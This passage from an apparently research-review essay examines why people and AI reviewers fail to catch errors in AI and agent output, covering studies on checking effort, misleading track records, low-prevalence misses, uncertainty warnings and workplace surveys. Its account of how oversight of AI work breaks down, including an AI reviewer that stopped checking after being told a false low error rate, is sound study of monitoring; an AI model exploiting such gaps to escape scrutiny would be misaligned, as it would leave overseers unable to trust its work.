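*The checker may not know enough.* This most likely explains the hotel review results, since people who can't tell fake reviews from genuine ones gain little by rereading them. It explains the results for Johnson's X-rays less well, because participants had correctly diagnosed some of the same animals alone before following the AI to a wrong answer. Some of those correct diagnoses were probably lucky guesses, as there were only two options. A better test would have people diagnose each X-ray several times without help, to find the ones they reliably get right. If higher stakes still led them to abandon those answers, a lack of knowledge would not explain why.

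*The output may be hard to verify.* A manager who knows what a correct youth ticket price would look like still can't check the agent's figure if the price isn't in the log. To test this explanation, researchers could vary only how easily people can reach the evidence, keeping the people and the errors the same. If higher stakes began to improve detection once the price was one click away, poor access would have been the obstacle. The agent study gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because its improved display made the evidence easier to reach and people caught no more errors.

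*Pressure may make people defer.* Someone who fears blame might feel safer being wrong with the AI than being wrong alone. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers in which responsibility appeared to override logical reasoning about AI advice, though it recorded only what the managers said they would do. In the film-question experiments, by contrast, people followed the AI less when they had money to lose. If pressure simply made people defer, they would accept more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Johnson found a significant difference between the groups only for wrong recommendations, but with a sample of 52, the study could easily have missed a difference for right ones. An experiment could hold the money constant and vary whether people must justify their decision to someone else. It should also vary the stakes between decisions, so that each person serves as their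 own comparison.

*People may spend the extra time checking the wrong part.* This fits the people who rechecked the arithmetic and the students who turned over the green card. Dissanayake and colleagues saw it in coding too. Some people ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect, although others produced the right evidence and misread it. To test this explanation, researchers could plant equally serious errors where people usually look, such as a total, and where they usually don't, such as a missing item, then raise the stakes and record what people open. If people spend the extra minutes adding up the total again, only the first kind of error will become easier to catch.

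A simpler experiment would offer some people a larger bonus and give others a one-line hint about what to check, such as "compare the account number with the one on file". If people given the hint catch more errors, they already had the knowledge and evidence they needed but were looking in the wrong place. If neither the bonus nor the hint helps, the next step is to teach people what a wrong entry looks like, and then to improve the evidence. Ideally, the experiment would use people's own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, criticizes research on oversight for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. People may also know more about what can go wrong in a supplier payment they make every month than in an X-ray of an imaginary animal.

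## Do people know where the AI is likely to be wrong?

People who concentrate their checking need to know where errors are likely, because a wrong belief can leave more errors than checking everything equally. A manager spent four minutes on each of the two tabs in a spreadsheet. The agent makes a mistake on 9% of the tabs it types from scanned invoices and on 1% of those it copies from the accounting system. In the search model, with κ = 5 minutes for each tab, her even split leaves an error in about 4.5% of spreadsheets. Spending all eight minutes on the invoice tab would lower that to 2.8%, while spending them all on the accounting tab would raise it to 9.2%.

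### Knowing only the average

People often know roughly how good an AI is overall, but not how good it is at the task in front of them. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyzes how this affects the decision to rely on it. "Jagged" means that an AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks very similar.

In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points on the line, the AI has the exact answer. Between two of these points it has to estimate, and the expected squared error of its estimate is

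(distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) ÷ length of the gap

The error is close to zero near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

A user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap between known points than in a short one, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 meters. If the known points fall at random, the gap around a user's task is, on average, twice as long as the average gap, and her expected error is also twice the average across gaps. A benchmark that samples every gap equally would therefore overstate the AI's reliability in use.

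Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, doing without the AI is worth 0, and the value of an answer falls in proportion to its error. Her *tolerance* is the error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. This tolerance is lower when more is at stake or when answers are harder to verify. If she can't tell how large the error is on each task, she has to make one decision for all of them. She relies on the AI for everything if its average error is below her tolerance, and for nothing if it is above.

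A user who could see the AI's error on each task could decide when to rely on it. When the average error equals the user's tolerance, Gans's formulas imply that she would rely on the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about 0.34 per task, while a user who couldn't see the errors would gain nothing by relying on it. If the tolerance were half the average error, the informed user would still gain about 0.18 per task, and the other would stop using the AI.

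A better AI has more known points, so the gaps between them are shorter and its errors are smaller. In the model, however, the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average length, so the errors are no easier to locate.

Gans's users can only accept an answer or do without it, while real users can also check it. But someone who knows only the AI's average reliability still has no reason to check one task harder than another when the stakes are equal, and the manager checked her two tabs equally hard. Gans adds that a user with a noisy signal of reliability would fall somewhere between the blind user and the informed one. The better people's signals are, the closer they come to the informed user.

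### Guessing from one task to another

People might predict where an AI will be wrong from how it did on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, and call the pattern in them the *human generalization function*.

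For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they were fairly consistent. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that used only whether the AI's previous answer was right. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changed people's expectations more often than a right one (46% against 32%).

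But people can make consistent inferences that are wrong. After seeing the model Llama-2 correctly track players' positions through a series of swaps in a soccer match, people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. After seeing it work out an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, which it also got wrong.

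Errors like these can make a more capable AI worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all her math, including single-variable calculus. She would have made fewer mistakes with the weaker model, because she would have trusted it only with arithmetic.

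To look for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would expect from eight language models after seeing one answer. Their score is higher when people would be confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about those that are wrong. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Score if right and wrong answers count equally | Score if a wrong answer counts 99 times as much |
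|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst when mistakes were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in the situations where it does the most harm.

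The reversal is small, however. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 in the last column, and the calculation used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the models' order could easily be due to chance. The level of the scores is more informative. When wrong answers count 99 times as much, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. That doubt was below 40% for every model, so on average people would have given an AI a better than 60% chance of being right on questions it was about to get wrong.

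These models date from 2023 or earlier, and their ranking is now out of date. The way people draw inferences may have changed less, since the survey didn't name a model. But the survey tested inferences from a single answer, and regular users have seen many more.

### Hard for people, hard for the AI?

People also seem to judge an AI by what other people find hard. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which Dreyfuss and Raux found that people applied human notions of difficulty to a language model even where those notions didn't fit. It also cites evidence that people are good at predicting another person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing so for a language model. For example, a person who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but an AI that can do calculus won't necessarily be able to.

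*Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models the small tasks that economists use to make laboratory participants work for their pay. Every model got all the additions right, though economists consider addition one of the more demanding tasks. The models did much worse at counting the zeros in an image, which people find tedious but easy. A user who rechecked the sums and trusted the counts would have found no errors in the sums and missed the errors in the counts.

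Other results are more favorable to human judgment. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, compared several generations of models and found that questions people considered easy were generally easier for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, the models made mistakes and people did not reliably spot them. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the errors. These models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

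In *SciPredict* (2026), models and human experts predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that the experts had rated as easier to predict, but the models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Experts may therefore be better than general users at telling which questions in their field a model is likely to get wrong.

Even when difficulty is a useful signal of where errors are likely, someone who treats "easy" as "safe" can miss many of them. Suppose an agent does 90 easy jobs with an error rate of 2% and 10 hard ones with an error rate of 15%. Each hard job deserves more checking, but the easy jobs contain 1.8 of the 3.3 expected errors. Someone who checks only the hard jobs would therefore miss more than half of the expected errors.

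### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this problem, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did tasks similar to their ordinary work. About half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task GPT-4 did well. Those who used GPT-4 were faster and produced better work.

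The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The table also shows grades for coherence and persuasiveness from readers who didn't know which answer was right.

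| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI finished sooner than those without it but were wrong more often. The group also given prompting materials did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

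Over-trust would produce this pattern. The task looked ordinary because it resembled the cases the firm uses in job interviews, and GPT-4 did impressively on much of the consultants' other work. If they assumed it was just as good here, they would have spent little time looking for a mistake. Dell'Acqua and colleagues favor this explanation and say the limits of the AI's ability were not obvious to the consultants.

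But Lijo points out that low stakes would produce the same pattern. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 was often wrong on such a task might still have checked little if a wrong answer would hardly hurt her. The AI groups traded accuracy for time at a rate that makes sense only if fixing a wrong answer takes less than about 48 minutes of work. That trade would be reckless with a real client, but the company in the task was hypothetical.

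The consultants had something to lose, because everyone who made an honest effort received credit toward their annual bonus except the bottom 5% of performers. Supervisors also learned who was in the top 20%. For someone in the middle, one wrong answer might have made no difference. But the firm did not reward finishing early, so checking less only saved them effort.

A third possibility is that some consultants did check, and the AI's well-argued answer misled them anyway. The accuracy and time figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate on the task. If consultants who knew the rate checked more and got more answers right, over-trust would explain at least part of the result. If they checked no more than consultants who weren't told, low stakes would be the better explanation. It would also help to ask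 consultants, before they submit their answer, how likely the AI is to be wrong.

The experiment also used only one task of this kind, which the researchers chose because the AI failed at it. It shows that experienced people can fail to spot such a task, but not how often they encounter one.

### Who checks, and what prompts them

People usually describe their checking as at least partly selective. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of survey respondents said that high-stakes subjects lead them to double-check a chatbot, though their answers also indicated that they did so inconsistently. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), many users described checking as a standing habit. Mathematical errors and made-up references most often made them doubt a chatbot. The results in *Artificial Effort* suggest that the suspicion about math is out of date, at least for simple addition.

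In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log the pages 199 participants visited while answering six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked and earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

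Most people were consistent across the six questions, with 82 always consulting a website other than an AI tool and 63 never doing so. The other 54 looked up only some answers. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have been selective in other ways, for example by asking a second chatbot. Still, people were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. If they were relying on an answer sounding wrong, they didn't recognize errors well enough for it to show up in the data.

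General trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether someone visited a website than how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. People whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about a fifteenth of the odds of visiting a website that people with average trust had. Thinking a question was one standard deviation harder than usual for the chatbot raised the odds by about half.

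Yazan and colleagues conclude that prior trust drives the decision to check, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who looked up all six answers and found three of them wrong would probably report less trust than someone who looked up none, so some of the relationship may be due to checking changing people's trust. The difficulty ratings have the same problem, because participants gave them after answering each question.

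Checking every answer or none may be reasonable. The researchers had chosen obscure questions that tend to confuse chatbots, and right and wrong answers looked alike. Deming's rule of inspecting all factory parts or none applies in that situation. For £0.10 a question, one person could reasonably decide that looking things up wasn't worth the trouble, while another might check because they wanted to be right. A stronger test would mix questions that people know chatbots handle well with questions they know chatbots get wrong, to see whether the same people still check all or none.

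Participants' cues about when to trust the chatbot sometimes misled them. Those who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. So were those who got a warm version of the chatbot, which called each question amazing and used emojis. The warm tone had no clear effect on how often people looked things up, so it seems to have influenced which answer they chose when their sources disagreed. The link between the warm tone and accepting wrong answers was only modestly significant, and the study tested many relationships. Participants also had to be willing to install tracking software, so they may not be typical users.

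### When the work looks finished

Agents usually deliver documents, spreadsheets or working programs, which users may check less closely than answers in a chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI classifier recorded whether users did things such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as code or a document.

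| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Made the goal clear | 14.7 points more common |
| Specified a format | 14.5 points more common |
| Pointed out missing context | 5.2 points less common |
| Checked facts | 3.7 points less common |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 3.1 points less common |

Users who wanted an artifact put more effort into the request and less into questioning the result. Anthropic suggests this may be because polished work looks finished, but it didn't measure polish and offers other explanations. Someone who asks for a web page may care more about how it looks than about facts. Users may also check the result outside the conversation, by running code or showing a report to a colleague. An experiment could test the effect of polish by giving people the same content, with the same errors, in a rough version and a polished one.

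Polished writing is a poor guide to whether AI work is right. Among the consultants who gave the wrong recommendation, those who had used GPT-4 wrote more coherent and persuasive reports than those who hadn't. Their wrong reports scored roughly 7 out of 10, after adjusting for differences between the groups, while correct reports written without AI averaged 6. A client choosing between these reports by the quality of the writing would often have picked the wrong one. When people do all the work, careful presentation may be some evidence of careful thought, because both take time, but an AI can produce the presentation without the thought.

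Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

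One way to narrow the gap between the model's confidence and the reader's is to word explanations to match the model's internal confidence. When the researchers did this, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only as far as a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and most did better than chance at telling which ones they would solve. In *SciPredict*, by contrast, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they had predicted an experiment correctly. An agent's warning that it is unsure about the scanned invoices could therefore help the manager decide what to check in her eight minutes, but the lack of a warning about the accounting tab would be weak evidence that its figures are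 right.

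## How checking responds to track records and warnings

The manager started checking less after ten good spreadsheets. Ten was too few, but it was reasonable to let results guide her, because an agent rarely comes with a known error rate for her kind of work. She should check less after good results and more after mistakes, but it is hard to adjust by the right amount, especially when mistakes are rare and some are never found.

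### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it far more often when it rarely appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. In some experiments, making the target rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%, with nothing else changed. In a phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players screening luggage for illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

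Professionals can also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test in which researchers added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

According to Caruso and colleagues, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting a target, and don't become much worse at telling targets from other things. The earlier signal-detection example showed that demanding more evidence is partly sensible.

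Other misses look more like carelessness. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Feedback after every picture can make the problem worse, because people learn from it how rare the targets are. Feedback gave people a reason to check in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the chatbot was wrong half the time, but when errors are rare, it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

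Higher rewards help people find rare targets, but only somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. If the same is true of office work, a manager may spend too much effort looking for common, cheap mistakes and too little looking for the rare $18,000 one.

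Another remedy is to plant targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra searches with a known target and gave feedback on them. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A firm that planted errors in an agent's work might therefore make its reviewers better mainly at finding the kinds of errors it planted.

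All of this evidence comes from searching images for things like tumors or knives, which is different from finding a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet. Research on supervising machines is a closer comparison. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) among the studies showing that reliable automation can make people complacent, so they monitor it less. This complacency may persist even after a serious failure. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

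### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when errors are rarer, a more accurate AI could lead to worse work. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each had about an hour to go through 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview, based only on math ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

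Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. They got feedback on the first twelve applications, eight of which came with AI recommendations. The table covers the remaining 32, which had no feedback but counted toward a bonus of up to $20. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

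| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Right decisions | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72% | – |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75% | 53% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters spent much less time with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one, a statistically significant difference. The differences in how many sections of each application they opened and in right decisions (one point) were not significant. On a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI did 0.2 points better, which was borderline significant.

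Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the paper's title suggests that the better AI put people to sleep. The two AI groups differed because recruiters with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer than those with no AI. They may have needed the time to work out when to disagree with the AI. Their extra time fell from about 12 seconds in the first half of the task to 8 in the second, while their advantage in accuracy hardly changed.

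The agreement figure for the 75% AI is also strange. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time would agree on about 63% of candidates even without seeing each other's answers. These recruiters saw the AI's answers and agreed with only 53% of them, so it may be unwise to rely much on that column.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done better by copying it, since they overruled it often enough to bring their own accuracy down to 74%. Even recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong lost about 15 percentage points by overruling it. Collins also notes that the instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in more than the percentage. For instance, one was described as having made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

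### When checking less is justified

These recruiters checked recommendations by forming their own opinions, which were right less often than the AI with 85% accuracy. They would have been justified in spending less time checking, unless they could tell which recommendations were wrong.

Checking less can be justified even when it lets more errors through. Dell'Acqua's theoretical model assumes that a person who makes the effort to check always finds the right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she should check everything, which gains her 0.9 per decision. If the AI improves to 95%, she should check nothing, which gains her 0.95 on average, even though 5% of her decisions are now wrong. In the search model, a better AI leaves the error rate of checked work unchanged. The results differ because a person in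 Dell'Acqua's model can only check completely or not at all.

She cuts her checking too far if she stops because she thinks the AI is right 95% of the time when the real figure is 80%. This can happen even to someone who keeps careful records, because the records contain only the errors she found.

Suppose an agent gets 3% of jobs wrong and each missed error wastes 600 minutes. In the search model, with κ = 5 and R = 10 as before, the manager should check each job for 6.3 minutes. That finds 72% of the errors, so she records an error rate of about 2.2%. If she treats this as the true rate, she cuts her checking to 4.7 minutes, finds fewer errors and lowers her estimate again. After seven such adjustments she stops checking altogether, though the agent still gets 3% of jobs wrong.

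With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the same habit would do little harm, because her estimate would settle at about 9%. The spiral happens only when the true rate is below about 3.4%, so the risk is greatest with agents that are fairly good. She can escape it by occasionally checking a few jobs much more thoroughly than usual, or by learning of errors that surface later.

### Programmers and silent defects

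Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Most said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One checked the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Some knowingly cut corners, while others realized only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

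The researchers then gave 36 programmers two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third. Participants' code had to pass a set of basic tests before they could submit it, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these tests didn't cover every requirement. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

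As described in the opening section, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and were usually confident even when they failed. The table shows their progress in each round.

| Silent-defect tasks on which participants | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
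| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People did some extra checking about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognizing and fixing defects. The improvements in the second and third rows could be due to chance. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.2 out of 5 to 4.1. Seeing their results probably helped. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The participant was right to suspect a trap, since the agent's first attempt was wrong on two tasks out of three. A user whose agent is nearly always right would have much less reason to change.

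Visible failures seemed to matter too, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

The evidence for that is weak. The group with a correct task in between had only six people, and their silent defect always came last in the round. When the silent defect came before the round's visible failure, participants fixed 39%. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. Perhaps people assumed that the agent had already made its mistake for the round, or these six were unlucky or tired. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but it could easily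 be much smaller in a larger experiment.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. Frequent users may have seen hundreds of finished jobs without learning which ones contained a silent defect, so they may have learned little about where to look.

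### When the mistake comes late

The order of successes and failures also affects how much people say they trust an AI. Freel and colleagues showed 364 online participants 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants imagined themselves either as military operators looking for security threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. For most of them, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and an earlier group had rated it as severe or not severe. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

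Average trust was 3.03 after a severe mistake and 3.27 after a minor one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The researchers found significant differences between individual groups only in the military version. When they excluded participants who had seen no mistake, the greater effect of severity at the end was no longer significant.

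It makes sense to care about a mistake's severity, since a worse mistake means higher stakes. Caring about its position is harder to justify. One error in 14 is the same record whether it comes first or last, unless the AI may have changed along the way. A late mistake could reasonably count for more after a model update, for example. Some participants said an early mistake bothered them less after a run of correct answers. Those who saw the mistake last saw no correct answers between it and their rating, so some of the drop might have faded with a few more images.

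The study measured trust but gave participants no work to check, so lower ratings might not have led to more checking. Still, if checking follows trust, a manager whose agent made a mistake yesterday will check more than a manager whose agent made the same mistake last month, even if the agents are equally reliable.

### Answers that come with a warning

An agent can also attach a warning to a particular output, so the user doesn't have to rely on its overall record. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied phrases such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that these phrases motivate people to verify answers, and report positive effects on user experience.

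People who verified an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported trusting and relying on the agent less than those who checked the information sources, but they found the process smoother. These differences may partly reflect who uses each method, and they don't show whether either group caught more errors. Asisof and colleagues stress that users need some expertise to verify efficiently.

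A warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and it attaches a warning to half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Then 36% of the outputs with a warning are wrong, compared with 6% of those without. If an escaped error loses the user 600 minutes, then under the search model the user spends 19 minutes checking an output with a warning and 10 minutes checking one without, instead of 12 minutes on each.

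The user may wrongly take the absence of a warning to mean that an output is correct. If she checks only the outputs with warnings, she will miss errors in about 5% of all outputs, six times as many as if the agent gave no warnings and she checked everything properly. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) raises the related concern that expressions of uncertainty could increase overreliance by making a system seem more trustworthy than it is.

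*Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people's reliance on an answer depends on how confident it sounds, the subject, how human the system seems, and their earlier interactions with the system. "I'm not sure" might therefore have little effect on someone who has seen the agent succeed fifty times.

### AI reviewers with a false track record

Lijo ran the clearest test of what happens when a reviewer believes a misleading track record. The test used AI reviewers, so it provides no direct evidence about people. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed short financial briefs that another model had drafted. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some briefs had one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Given those times, checking all nine figures is worthwhile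 if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every figure in about half of them, and at 10% or more it checked every figure in every brief. It almost never checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors. Lijo estimates that the reviewer lost only a few minutes per brief by ignoring this option.

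Lijo then used 40 briefs of which 30% contained an error, and varied what the reviewer's instructions said about the drafting model.

| Instructions about the error rate | Briefs with no lookups | Briefs that kept a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3% (false), with advice to treat it as unverified | not reported | 17.5% |

With the false 3% rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed three-quarters of the errors. Using the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong, and every error it missed was in a figure it had not checked.

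The advice to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this advice, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The warning was general and gave the reviewer no other error rate to use in its calculation.

The experiment also included a case where stopping review would have been justified. In 140 briefs where Lijo planted no errors, the drafting model made none. In a separate test, a reviewer unaware of this record checked every figure in 20 of those briefs and found nothing to correct. Assuming the briefs were independent, about 67 clean ones would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below the 4.5% threshold.

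Lijo tested one reviewing model, whose instructions stated the costs. People rarely have a price for each lookup, and they may not believe an error rate they are told.

### What a human experiment would need

A comparable experiment on people would need to vary the true and stated error rates separately, with some rates high enough to make checking worthwhile and some too low. It would have to pay participants real money based on both errors and time, because people put their own value on an extra minute. The researchers could create over-trust without lying by quoting an accurate error rate from easier work, as a vendor might.

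The experiment should also compare people who read an error rate with people who learn it from a series of results. Among those who learn from results, some should find out about every error and others only about the ones they caught. If those who find out only about the errors they caught check less and less, while those who find out about every error don't, that would be evidence of the spiral described earlier.

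The researchers could test how long a failure keeps people alert by placing zero, one or several correct jobs between a visible failure and a silent defect, using the same mix of tasks in each position. If each person faced one silent defect, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 30% one, compared with the six people in Dissanayake and colleagues' smallest group.

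Studies with low error rates need even more participants. If 100 participants each checked 20 outputs at a 3% error rate, they would encounter only 60 errors in total.

Finally, the researchers would have to record which evidence people opened and how long they spent. Lijo's reviewer corrected every error it looked at, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, there were five cases in which a programmer produced evidence of the defect and failed to recognize it. People who make that mistake need help interpreting what they find, which a more accurate error rate would not provide.

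## How checking is distributed at work

Researchers plant the errors and set the stakes in an experiment, but nobody knows how many errors there are at work. So to study checking there, researchers have to ask people how they check or look at what the software they use recorded.

### What workers say

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarizes a survey by Lee and colleagues, who asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI for a task. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. They reported more when they were confident that they could do the task themselves or evaluate the AI's output.

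The search model predicts roughly this pattern, because checking looks less worthwhile to people who expect few errors and more worthwhile to people who find errors quickly. But critical thinking covers more than checking, and the same people rated both their thinking and their confidence. The results don't show whether that confidence was justified.

In Lee and colleagues' study, general trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking, although it was the best predictor of looking things up in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks, where a person's view of the AI's ability at that task probably matters more than their general trust.

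*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) cites the same survey's finding that AI moves effort from producing work to verifying it, combining it and overseeing the task. People could therefore spend less time thinking overall and still check more than before.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is a much larger survey. Its fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports a sample of more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom intentionally used AI in their jobs. KPMG is a consulting firm, and its Australian branch helps fund one researcher's post, as Lockey and Gillespie disclose in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

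In the survey, 66% of workers who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who said they had done so "rarely" and 42% who answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". Asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never.

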